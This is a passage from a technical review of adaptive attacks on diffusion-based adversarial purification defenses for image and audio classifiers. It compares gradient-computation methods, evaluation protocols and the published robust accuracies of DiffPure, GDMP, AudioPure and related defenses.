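The first difficulty is memory. Computing ∂ε_θ/∂x_t requires the network's internal activations from that step, and ordinary backpropagation stores the activations of every step until it has finished, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps on a 40 GB graphics card.

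The second is randomness. The noise that the purifier adds at each step does not appear in A_t, but it determines the image x_t at which the network is differentiated, so every run has a different gradient. Yuezhang and Wei found that the purifier's random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in a purified image as small changes to the input did. When they purified one image repeatedly with fresh draws, the directions in which it moved had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.93 when they fixed the draws and varied the input slightly.

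The third is numerical error. The attacker has to compute each factor A_t at the exact image x_t that the purifier passed through. If the attacker's copy is slightly off, the error carries over into every earlier step, and over 100 steps it can outweigh the true gradient.

### Four ways to get a gradient

The adjoint method treats the reverse process as a differential equation, dx/dt = h(x, t). If a(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to x(t), then

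da/dt = −(∂h/∂x)ᵀ · a.

The attacker solves this equation from the purified image back to the noised one, and recovers x(t) along the way by solving the original equation in the same direction, so only the current state has to stay in memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but a numerical solver takes finite steps and doesn't retrace its path perfectly. Nie and colleagues used this method in their original tests of DiffPure.

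BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass, needs no memory for the purifier's activations.

Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process, a shortened purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. It fits in memory, so the attacker can backpropagate through it directly and get the exact gradient of a slightly different purifier. For DiffPure they used 20 steps instead of 100. They then tested the finished adversarial images against the full purifier.

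Checkpointing computes the gradient of the real purifier by doing some of the work twice:

1. Run the purifier, saving only the image x_t at each step and any random noise that the gradient depends on.
2. Go to the last step and run it again from its saved input, this time keeping the activations.
3. Backpropagate through that step and discard the activations.
4. Repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the noised image.

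The saved images take up little space, so peak memory is roughly that of a single step. The method requires one extra forward pass. In Kang and colleagues' tests, memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, while an earlier method that kept all the activations could not handle 30 steps.

The table compares the four methods on DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16, using robust accuracies collected in *ADBM*.

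| Gradient | Memory for the purifier | Source of error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | None | Ignores the purifier's derivative | 81.40% |
| Adjoint | About one step | Numerical solver | 71.29% |
| Surrogate | Grows with the number of surrogate steps | Differentiates a shorter purifier | 51.13% |
| Checkpointing | About one step, plus saved images | None if the replay is exact | 45.83% |

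The attacks behind these numbers differ in more than the gradient. The adjoint result is Nie and colleagues' own, and the surrogate result is Lee and Kim's. But tests that change only the gradient give the same order.

The checkpointed attack requires a lot of computation. It used 200 PGD steps with 20 random runs per step and 100 network evaluations per run, or 400,000 evaluations for each image. Doubling the number of random runs left accuracy at 45.64%, and doubling the PGD steps left it at 46.16%, so this attack had probably reached its limit.

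### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Lee and Kim ran their main tests on 512 images with WideResNet-28-10, again using 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the surrogate. The attack was weaker when the surrogate followed the purifier less closely. Accuracy was 50.12% with 10 surrogate steps instead of 20, and 62.93% with 4.

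Their most controlled comparison used a version of DiffPure with a deterministic reverse process of 10 steps, which is short enough to differentiate directly.

| Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.47% |
| Surrogate, 4 steps | 36.41% |
| Direct backpropagation, all 10 steps | 35.96% |

The purifier and the attack were the same in all three rows, so about half of the robustness measured with the adjoint method came from error in the attacker's gradient.

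The same happened to GDMP, a diffusion purifier that processes each image four times. GDMP also uses guidance, which pulls the image back toward the attacked input at every reverse step to preserve its content. The original evaluation used BPDA. Lee and Kim repeated that test, then used a surrogate with 24 steps instead of the original 144. They tried guidance based on squared error and guidance based on structural similarity.

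| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance seriously weakens the defense against attacks that use a better gradient than BPDA, presumably because pulling the image toward the attacked input also restores some of the perturbation. It looks like an improvement with no downside when developers measure only clean accuracy and robustness to BPDA. A weak attack can therefore lead a developer to pick the worst of several designs.

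Lee and Kim also compared PGD with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers. DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. The gap was much smaller at an L2 budget of 0.5, with 81.70% under AutoAttack and 79.45% under PGD with EOT. They recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers, though they gave PGD 200 steps and AutoAttack 100. Kassis and colleagues later used AutoAttack to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% in only 10 steps, with checkpointed gradients averaged over 128 random runs. Poor gradients may therefore explain much of why AutoAttack was weaker in the earlier test.

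Kang and colleagues combined checkpointing with an extra loss. Their attack, DiffAttack, maximizes

L_cls + λ · E_t[α(t) · d(x_t, x′_t)],

where L_cls is the usual classification loss, x_t is the image at step t of forward noising, x′_t is the image at the same step of the reverse process, and d is the distance between them. The weights α(t) and λ set how much the second term counts. Because this term acts directly on the intermediate images, part of the gradient has a shorter path to travel. DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, it lowered it from 40.93% to 28.13%.

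The extra loss probably contributed little. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% on the same classifier using an attack without that loss, so accurate gradients account for nearly all of the drop. In one of their ImageNet tests, adding the loss made the attack weaker.

*ADBM*'s 45.83% and Lee and Kim's 46.84% were measured on different classifiers, so they shouldn't be compared directly, as they sometimes are. On *ADBM*'s classifier, WideResNet-70-16, Lee and Kim's surrogate left DiffPure at 51.13%, so full gradients and a full-length attack lowered the figure by about five points.

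The team also varied the number of reverse steps, using a deterministic sampler called DDIM. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps, 42.16% with 5 and 41.41% with 1. A one-step purifier is about as easy to differentiate as an ordinary denoiser. If the attack had still been missing weaknesses because of the long chain, the 100-step version should have looked more robust. The extra 99 steps made the attack take roughly 100 times as much computation but added no protection against an attacker with enough computing power to run it.

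### Mistakes in the exact gradients

Checkpointing is exact only if the second run of each step matches the first. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier attack code and found several ways the two runs could differ. Their toolkit DiffBreak, presented at NeurIPS 2025, corrects these problems.

One fault is a rounding error. A widely used library for solving stochastic differential equations stores the time in a different numerical format from the code that replays the steps, so their time values become slightly different. On the one image Kassis and colleagues used to measure this, the error in the gradient exceeded 90% of the correct gradient's size after 30 steps. After 100 steps it was as large as the correct gradient, which is no better than having no gradient. They think several earlier attacks had this fault.

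Earlier code also computed gradients incorrectly for guided purifiers such as GDMP. The attacked image is both the starting point and the target of the guidance at every step, but the code differentiated only through the starting point. Guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software turns off by default. On the test image, leaving the guidance out of the differentiation caused an error larger than the correct gradient.

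MimicDiffusion, another purifier, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so code that ignores the guidance computes no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported robust accuracy of about 92%. When researchers restored the missing gradient path and purified each image 128 times with different random noise, accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 was 25.78% by majority vote, and only 2.73% when a single error counted as a failure.

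Most earlier attacks also averaged the gradient over too few random runs, usually 10 to 20. Kassis and colleagues found that the average kept getting steadier up to about 64 runs. DiffBreak processes the runs in parallel, which is about 41 times as fast for 128 runs as doing them one after another.

For DiffPure, the effect of these corrections depends on which earlier attack they are compared with. A full-gradient attack by Liu and colleagues had left DiffPure at 62.11%, 14 points above DiffBreak's 48.05%, but Lee and Kim's surrogate had already reached 46.84%. Kassis and colleagues list Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, their average plus one standard deviation, which makes DiffBreak appear slightly stronger in the table. DiffBreak used 10 attack steps against Lee and Kim's 200, so a similar result is still a good one. On GDMP, where the guidance gradient matters, DiffBreak did better, with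 19.53% against 24.06%.

### Scoring a single random purification

Apart from the 17% for DiffPure, all the robust accuracies given so far for DiffPure and GDMP come from purifying the finished adversarial image once and checking the label. For a random defense, that can be misleading. If each purification of an attacked image has a chance p of producing the wrong label, the image passes a single test with probability 1 − p. If the attacker submits it N times, the probability that every answer is right is only

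(1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.2, the image survives one submission 80% of the time and ten submissions 11% of the time.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that defenders should test for this whenever an attacker needs only one success, as in a login attempt. In their worst-of-N evaluation, the attack succeeds if any of N random purifications is misclassified. They usually set N to 10, assuming that the system blocks anyone who fails more than 10 times. They also prove that an evaluator must test at least M purifications to get an unbiased estimate of the risk from M submissions.

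With DiffPure, 46.3% of attacked images were classified correctly after some purifications and wrongly after others. Testing only one purification overstated robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points.

Part of the risk exists even without a perturbation. DiffPure classified 90.98% of purified clean images correctly on average, but it classified only 76.56% of the images correctly in all ten purification runs. Almost a quarter of clean images would therefore fail a worst-of-10 test.

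Wang and colleagues also argue that EOT can weaken an attack. One perturbation may work against some random purifications while the rest require a different one, and the averaged gradient then works poorly on both groups. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives these more weight. To save time, it computes the classifier's gradient for every purified copy, adds these gradients up, and backpropagates the sum through one representative purification. DiffHammer came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

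Kassis and colleagues reran three attacks with corrected gradients, using 256 images, WideResNet-70-16 and up to 100 attack steps. The "original code" column gives the accuracies that Wang and colleagues published for the same attacks.

| Purifier | Attack | Worst-of-10, original code | Worst-of-10, corrected | Majority of 10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard full-gradient | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
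| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Standard full-gradient | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The corrections lowered worst-of-10 accuracy by 12 to 34 points. The standard attack also changed from PGD to AutoAttack between the two columns, which may account for some of the drop in those rows. In Kassis and colleagues' own worst-of-10 test, BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity when computing gradients, left DiffPure at 32.81% accuracy. The supposedly exact gradient in the original code left it at 36.91%, so that gradient was no more effective for the attack than BPDA.

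Kassis and colleagues conclude that a standard attack with correct gradients needs no special additions, and they attribute the differences between attacks in the worst-of-10 column to chance. This is debatable for DiffPure, where DiffHammer broke 18 more of the 256 images than the standard attack did, which is a lot for chance alone. But in the majority-vote column, DiffHammer had almost no advantage over the standard attack on DiffPure and did clearly worse on GDMP.

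The worst-of-10 test is also harsher than its name suggests, because it purifies the image ten times at every attack step and stops at the first error. Over 100 steps, an image may go through 1,000 random purifications. An image with a constant 1% chance of error per purification would almost certainly count as broken, even if the perturbation did nothing.

Kassis and colleagues also ran a fixed test in which they purified only the final image, 20 times, after a 20-step attack. On the same classifier, DiffPure scored 35.16%, about twice the worst-of-10 result of 17.19%, though the shorter attack explains some of the difference. The worst-of-10 result therefore fairly reflects the risk for a service that lets people retry freely, such as a spam filter, but overstates it for a system that accepts only a few attempts.

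### Majority voting

Kassis and colleagues suggest that defenders purify each input several times and return the most frequent label. Unlike randomized smoothing, this provides no guarantee, but it takes far fewer runs.

Voting helps when most purifications are correct. With two possible labels, an attacker has to make more than half of the purifications wrong instead of relying on an occasional unlucky draw. If p is 0.2, the chance that at least six of ten purifications are wrong is about 0.6%, but if the attacker raises p to 0.6, it rises to 63%.

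The gain depends on the number of votes. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the time needed to purify one image on an A100 graphics card.

| Votes | DiffPure | GDMP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 8.59% | 5.29 s |
| 10 | 39.45% | 16.80% | 6.54 s |
| 128 | 47.72% | 32.81% | 26.53 s |

The attacker in the last row also averaged gradients over 128 runs, so the defense improved even against better gradients. Ten votes took little extra time because the card processes them together. But even with 128 votes, the classifier still mislabeled more than half of the attacked images, and further tests suggested that more votes would hardly help. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy with eight votes was between 29.69% and 32.83%.

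The advantage of exact gradients is also clearer with majority voting than with a single purification. DiffPure with ten votes kept 43.75% accuracy under an attack with surrogate gradients and 39.45% under one with exact gradients.

### Low-frequency perturbations

PGD changes each pixel separately, and the purifier's random noise can easily mask these changes. Kassis and colleagues therefore adapted UnMarker, a method for removing watermarks from images, into a low-frequency attack that changes neighboring pixels together.

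The attack passes the image through a chain of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. The weights vary from pixel to pixel, and the attack learns them along with a direct change δ to the image. If F is the whole chain, the attack minimizes

ℓ(F(x + δ)) + c · max(LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0).

The loss ℓ falls as the defended system becomes less confident in the correct label. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look. The second term, weighted by c, applies only when LPIPS exceeds 0.05.

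The following robust accuracies are for systems that already use majority voting.

| Dataset | Classifier | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 3.13% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 0.00% | 0.39% |

These results are not directly comparable with the series that fell from 71% to 46% and 17%, because the attacker has a different budget. LPIPS limits the visible difference but not the change to any single pixel, so a pixel can change by far more than 8/255. Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 threshold from earlier work on watermarks, which had found changes within that limit hard to notice. They did not run a new study with viewers.

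The attack also reduced an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 0.78%. Such classifiers often keep more than 60% accuracy when perturbations are limited to 8/255, so much of the attack's strength must come from exceeding the norm bound, regardless of the defense. It is just as much of a threat, since a real attacker only has to avoid being noticed.

Kassis and colleagues expect speech purifiers to have the same weaknesses, but they tested only images.

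### Attempts to repair the purifier

Lee and Kim purified each image eight times, lightly at first and more strongly toward the end, and took a vote over ten runs. On WideResNet-28-10, this raised robust accuracy from DiffPure's 46.84% to 55.82%. But the defense takes 470 denoising steps per run, and the strongest surrogate they used to attack it had seven steps. Shortening DiffPure's surrogate from 20 steps to 4 had raised its apparent accuracy by 16 points, so some of the new method's lead may come from the attack using a poor gradient.

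The *ADBM* team retrained the diffusion model instead. Ordinary training shows the network only clean images with Gaussian noise, although at test time the noised image also contains a perturbation δ. Their adversarial diffusion bridge model includes δ in the training input:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε + c_t · δ

c_t = ᾱ_t* · (1 − ᾱ_t) / (√ᾱ_t · (1 − ᾱ_t*)).

At the purification step t*, c_t equals √ᾱ_t*, so the input contains the whole perturbation, scaled in the same way as the image. As t falls to 0, so does c_t. The network learns to predict

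ε + c_t · δ / √(1 − ᾱ_t),

which is the noise and the perturbation together. Subtracting it should therefore leave the clean image.

The team produced δ during training by attacking a frozen classifier through the purifier with three PGD steps. They kept the noise fixed within each training step to avoid averaging over random runs. Retraining took about a tenth as many steps as training the original model. The table compares the retrained purifier with DiffPure and with an adversarially trained classifier. All three use WideResNet-70-16, and both purifiers run five reverse steps.

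| Defense | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| Retrained bridge | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |

The bridge, which had trained on L∞ attacks, gained 5.5 points against them, 5.3 against L1 attacks and 2.5 against L2 attacks, with standard deviations of about two points. These are modest gains in ordinary robust accuracy, not in a worst-of-N test. The adversarially trained classifier was far better against L∞ attacks but far worse against the other two types, which it had not seen in training. Purification therefore has an advantage when the defender can't predict the type of attack.

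Diffusion purification and adversarial training don't combine well. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the classifier's accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%.

Purifiers also do well against attackers who can't use gradients. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, DiffPure had 93.93% accuracy on clean images. *ADBM* tested three attacks that only query the system and one that transfers perturbations from an undefended classifier, all at 8/255, and accuracy never fell below 91%. The retests therefore don't contradict purifiers' good results in weaker tests.

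### How much of the remaining robustness is randomness

Yuezhang and Wei divide a purifier's measured robustness into two parts. The first, which they call genuine, is the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the purifier's random draws. They attribute it to the way the purifier shrinks small changes. The rest comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the draws. They cite a test by Liu and colleagues in which DiffPure kept 16.8% accuracy when the draws were fixed, compared with about 46% under attacks that average over them. By that measure, nearly two thirds of the robustness that remained under the averaging attacks came from randomness.

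They explain this geometrically. For a given set of draws, the perturbations that fool the classifier lie within a certain angle of the best attack direction, like a cap on a sphere. With other draws the cap is somewhere else, and an averaged gradient may point into few of the caps. If the best directions for K sets of draws were all at right angles, their average would have a cosine similarity of 1/√K with each one, or about 0.32 for ten sets. EOT finds the direction that works best on average across draws, but sometimes no single direction works well across them. Wang and colleagues' groups of purifications with different weaknesses are a simpler version of the same idea.

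Whether this second part counts as real protection is disputed. Yuezhang and Wei describe it as gradient masking that EOT can't remove. But a real attacker can't know the draws in advance, however good the gradients are. If no single perturbation works for most draws, the difficulty comes from the defense rather than a flaw in the attack. The protection is still limited, because an attacker who can resubmit needs to succeed on only one draw. Majority voting removes much of that risk, and DiffPure's 39% to 48% under voting is probably the fairest estimate of what it achieves at 8/255 against an attacker with accurate gradients.

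## Attacks through diffusion purifiers for audio

Few researchers have tested audio diffusion purifiers with attacks computed through the purifier, and their results vary widely. AudioPure had 84% robust accuracy on spoken digits in its original evaluation, but as low as 29% in a later rerun with the same kinds of attack. In speaker verification and deepfake detection, adaptive attacks caused several times as much error as attacks prepared in advance. No test clearly combines exact gradients, averaging over random runs and repeated scoring, as image researchers now do, so the published figures probably overstate these purifiers' robustness.

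### AudioPure on spoken digits

Wu and colleagues ran PGD through AudioPure and the classifier together, at their usual budgets of 0.002 for L∞ and 0.253 for L2. The table gives the percentage of digits that each system still recognized after attacks of 10 and 100 steps. DiffSpec is their variant that purifies the mel spectrogram.

| System | Clean | L∞, 10 steps | L∞, 100 steps | L2, 10 steps | L2, 100 steps |
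|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 73 | 65 |
| DiffSpec | 99 | 92 | 71 | 74 | 49 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 84 |

AudioPure has the highest accuracy under both long attacks. Its accuracy under the L∞ attack stopped falling after about 70 steps, and averaging the gradient over more random runs (EOT) made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that the attack was close to optimal. DiffSpec would have ranked first under a ten-step L∞ attack.

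The paper doesn't give the number of recordings attacked. The whole-number percentages, and a test set of 100 recordings elsewhere in the paper, suggest about 100. With 100 recordings, the 84% has a standard error of 3.7 points, and AudioPure's 13-point lead over adversarial training is a little more than two standard errors of the difference.

The bigger doubt is whether the gradient was accurate. AudioPure runs its network only three times per recording, so ordinary backpropagation should fit on a single graphics card. Wu and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the reverse process backward from the purified recording. This method can be inaccurate even with few steps. On images, a ten-step purifier kept 70% accuracy against attacks using adjoint gradients but only 36% against attacks using direct backpropagation.

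The method may even be less accurate for a short process. For the reverse step from x_t to x_{t−1}, the correct gradient uses the network's derivative at the start of the step:

∂ε_θ(x_t, t)/∂x_t.

Wu and colleagues' solver, the Euler–Maruyama method, evaluates the equation at the point it has already reached. When it runs backward to compute gradients, that point would be the end of each purification step, x_{t−1}, which has a lower noise level than the start, x_t. The two points are nearly the same when a process has hundreds of small steps, but AudioPure's noise level falls from 0.0245 to 0.0173, then to 0.0100 and then to zero. The solver would therefore differentiate the network at noise levels between 29% and 100% below the correct ones. Measuring how much this changes the gradient's direction would require a comparison with direct backpropagation.

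This kind of error could also explain the flat EOT curve. Averaging over random runs removes only the error that varies from run to run. If the solver biases every gradient in a similar way, the average has that bias too, however many runs it includes. An attack that follows such a gradient can also stop improving after 70 steps without having found the best perturbation.

The L2 results are another reason for caution. The L2 budget allows every perturbation that the L∞ budget allows, so the best L2 attack does at least as much damage as the best L∞ attack. Moving from the L∞ to the L2 budget lowered accuracy by 6 points for adversarial training and 22 points for DiffSpec, but left AudioPure's accuracy unchanged. A robust system could have the same accuracy under both budgets, but an attack with a poor gradient would also produce this result.

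Wu and colleagues' test of larger budgets is mixed evidence. They used ten-step attacks and varied the purification step.

| L∞ budget | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

At step 1, accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows, so the gradients clearly carry some information. At step 5, quadrupling the budget does not lower accuracy further, and at step 10 an eightfold increase lowers it by only four points. Either the heavier noise hides the larger perturbations, or ten attack steps with a less accurate gradient are too weak to exploit them. The attack does succeed with much larger budgets. At step 5, accuracy was 82% for a budget of 0.01, 42% for 0.03 and zero for 0.05, which is only 6 dB below speech with an amplitude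 of 0.1.

The comparison with other defenses isn't quite fair either. An attacker can compute exact gradients for an adversarially trained classifier, so its 71% comes from a stronger test than AudioPure's 84%. The same applies to the TasNet denoiser, which Wu and colleagues trained with Joshi and colleagues' method. After 70 attack steps, accuracy was 1% with the denoiser trained on stored attacks and 41% after adversarial fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it for only 1,000 steps, which may understate how well the method works.

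AudioPure's protection also depends on the classifier behind it. Under a 70-step attack, accuracy was 79% to 85% for four classifiers that take spectrograms as input, but 70% for one that takes the raw waveform. In a test on four spoken keywords lasting up to 1.92 seconds, AudioPure had 91% accuracy on clean recordings and 61% under a ten-step attack. The digit classifier had 90% accuracy under a ten-step attack with the same purification step and budget, so the digit results may be close to a best case.

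Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees only the defended system's output scores. The attacker trains a copy of the classifier on those scores, attacks the copy, and submits the resulting audio to the defended system. AudioPure kept 99% accuracy at step 1 and 94% at step 5. But the copy contains no purifier, so its gradients give no direct information about how to get through one.

### A rerun with much lower accuracy

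*Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, a project page without named authors, reports a rerun of AudioPure on 100 recordings, repeated five times. The page also gives results for DualPure and the project's own defense, MultiDiff.

| System | Clean | L∞, 10 steps | L∞, 100 steps | L2, 10 steps | L2, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, original paper | 97 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
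| AudioPure, rerun | 95.2 | 80 | 63 | 59.6 | 29.2 |
| DualPure | 95.3 | 84.4 | 74 | 55 | 41.2 |
| MultiDiff, eight random starts | 97 | 87.6 | 83.2 | 57.6 | 43.8 |

In the rerun, L2 attacks lower AudioPure's accuracy far more than L∞ attacks do, as the larger set of allowed perturbations would suggest. Accuracy fell by about two points in both columns between 70 and 100 steps, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. If these numbers are right, AudioPure is less robust than the adversarially trained classifier in Wu and colleagues' tests, which kept 71% and 65% accuracy.

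The rerun is weak evidence on its own. The page doesn't give the perturbation budgets, the purification step or how the attack computed gradients, and a larger budget could explain the whole difference. The undefended classifier's accuracy is similar in both tests, but it is too close to zero to reveal a difference in budget. AudioPure's accuracy under FAKEBOB, an attack that needs only the system's scores, was about 78% in the rerun and 86% in the original. The rerun used only 53 recordings for this test, so the gap could be chance.

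In the rerun, the ranking of the three purifiers depends on the length of the attack. AudioPure has the highest L2 accuracy after ten steps and the lowest after 100.

*DualPure* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports more modest improvements of about 6.3% under white-box attacks and 1.08% under black-box attacks. DualPure first disrupts the waveform and then purifies the spectral features with a diffusion model. In the rerun, it beat AudioPure by 11 points under the long L∞ attack and 12 under the long L2 attack. It took 0.066 seconds per recording, compared with 0.499 for AudioPure.

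### Why plain noise fails and AudioPure does not

Bai and colleagues used 50 steps of MI-FGSM to attack front ends for a speaker verifier, computing the gradients through the whole system. The table compares their results for plain noise, AudioPure, PnP-Diff alone, and PnP-Diff followed by a denoiser. All figures are equal error rates over 4,000 trials.

| Front end | Purifier-unaware attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive examples, front end removed |
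|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| AudioPure, t* = 1 | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| PnP-Diff | 4.45% | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 4.10% | 9.35% | 2.70% |
| PnP-Diff, then AudioPure's denoiser | 4.35% | 11.95% | 14.60% |
| PnP-Diff, then its own denoiser | 5.45% | 20.60% | 5.10% |

The results for noise and AudioPure are hard to reconcile. At t* = 1, AudioPure's output is about as noisy as a recording with plain noise of 0.01 added, and removing the denoiser made almost no difference against stored attacks. Yet the adaptive attack causes four times as much error with plain noise as with AudioPure.

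The denoiser may help more against an adaptive attacker, though the other rows don't clearly support this explanation. With AudioPure, the attacker's perturbation has to survive both the added noise and a network that pulls recordings toward natural speech. But PnP-Diff has no denoiser, and its error is nearly as low as AudioPure's. Adding the denoiser that best cleans up PnP-Diff's output raises the error from 11.15% to 20.60%, perhaps because it removes noise that was protecting the verifier.

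The attack's gradients could also be less accurate for AudioPure than for plain noise. Adding noise has a derivative of exactly the identity, so each gradient is correct for its noise draw. The accuracy of gradients through AudioPure depends on how they are computed, which Bai and colleagues don't state. If they used the adjoint method from the AudioPure paper, the solver would differentiate the network at the wrong noise level, even in a single reverse step.

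The table suggests a problem with at least some of the gradients. The adaptive examples made for PnP-Diff and those made for PnP-Diff with AudioPure's denoiser both give an equal error rate of exactly 14.60% on the bare verifier. This rate moves in steps of about 0.05 points here, so two different sets of recordings would rarely match exactly. The match could be a coincidence, or the two sets could be the same, in which case the attack never took the denoiser into account.

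A shortage of random runs is a third possibility. Bai and colleagues don't mention EOT, but their attack does something similar. MI-FGSM moves each sample according to the sign of a running total,

g_{k+1} = μ · g_k + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁,

where J is the attacker's objective. They set μ to 1, so the total never forgets a gradient, and after 50 steps it combines 50 different noise draws. This was evidently enough to defeat plain noise. AudioPure may need more, because its noise also changes the point at which the attacker differentiates the denoiser.

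The attack also ran for only 50 steps. It could change each sample by up to 30 units on the 16-bit scale, but moved it only one unit per step, so reaching the limit took at least 30 steps. A sample may never reach the limit if noisy gradients often change its direction. Even on the undefended verifier, the error kept rising with more steps, from 69.35% after 50 to 77.75% after 100 and 81.20% after 200.

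Running the recordings that defeated plain noise through AudioPure would help to separate these explanations. The attack on plain noise treats the front end as the identity when it computes gradients, as BPDA would with AudioPure. If AudioPure's error stayed near 10%, the denoiser would be stopping these perturbations, but if it rose toward 40%, the published attack on AudioPure was too weak. Bai and colleagues don't report this test. Until someone runs it, 10.40% is best read as a lower bound on the error an adaptive attacker can cause within this budget.

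### Deepfake detection with an approximate gradient

Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that their adaptive attack on DGAP, the gated purifier, used a weaker gradient, which they obtained with BPDA. The attack ran 20 PGD steps, with eight random runs per step and an L∞ budget of 0.005. The adaptive columns come from 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, and the other columns from 600 of each. DiffPure here is DGAP's diffusion model without the gate.

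| Front end | AASIST, unaware | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, unaware | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92% | 64.17% | 21.04% | 23.33% |
| Quantization | 4.08% | 16.67% | 9.16% | 20.00% |
| Band-pass filter | 8.75% | 23.33% | 11.71% | 14.17% |
| Gaussian noise | 18.83% | 26.67% | 9.92% | 20.00% |
| DiffPure | 9.17% | 26.67% | 9.25% | 14.17% |
| DGAP | 4.25% | 25.00% | 4.33% | 13.33% |

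On AASIST, DGAP's equal error rate rises almost sixfold, and quantization, which just rounds the samples to coarser values, does better. With only 120 fakes, one recording changes the rate by about 0.8 percentage points. DGAP beats DiffPure by two recordings and quantization beats DGAP by ten, though even the latter difference could be partly chance. On RawGAT-ST, the attack barely succeeds even without a defense, so any defense can make little difference.

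Most of DGAP's loss comes from its gate. Under the unaware attacks, the gate flagged 93% of attacked recordings for AASIST and 94.4% for RawGAT-ST. Under the adaptive attack it flagged only 33.3% and 34.2%, because the attack kept the score gap just below the threshold.

To evade the gate, an attacked recording has to keep nearly the same score after light purification, which rules out the fragile perturbations that raise the score most. This is presumably why the error stays at 25% even though two thirds of the attacked recordings avoid strong purification.

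The true error is probably higher, because BPDA's identity gradient doesn't account for how the diffusion model alters small changes in the input. The attacker therefore uses part of the budget on changes that have no effect and misses others that would survive purification. On images, DiffPure kept 81% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 46% under an attack with exact gradients. BPDA may work better on DGAP than it did on the vocoder, because DGAP keeps the original phase. The identity also approximates rounding better than it approximates a diffusion model, so the attack on quantization was probably the more accurate one.

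BPDA is particularly poor at finding a way past the gate. The gate is a yes-or-no decision, so its own derivative gives the attacker no direction. A stronger attack would put the gate into the objective:

maximize E[s(ṽ)] − c · max(0, d − η).

Here s(ṽ) is the detector's final score, d is the score gap, η is the gate's threshold, and c sets how strongly the attack avoids being flagged. Since d is the detector's score before light purification minus its score afterward, its gradient is

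∇d = ∇s(v) − Jᵀ · ∇s(v̂),

where v is the attacked recording, v̂ is the lightly purified copy, and J is the derivative of the light purification. Replacing J with the identity leaves a small difference between two similar gradients, in which any error matters a great deal.

Computing J properly is slow but possible. For AASIST, light purification takes about 40 network steps and six seconds. Checkpointing runs the purifier twice and then backpropagates, which usually takes about as long as two more runs, so each computation of J takes about 24 seconds. At 160 computations per recording, an attack would take a little over an hour, and attacking all 120 fakes would take about five days on one graphics card. Strong purification of the flagged recordings would add more time.

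An attacker might also avoid the diffusion model. The detectors read the raw waveform, including its phase, which DGAP doesn't purify, so a perturbation that changes mostly the phase would pass through both light and strong purification. It would also produce a small score gap, so the gate would let it through. However, the overlapping windows of a spectrogram limit how freely an attacker can change phase without changing magnitude. Kayhan and Yan did not test such an attack.

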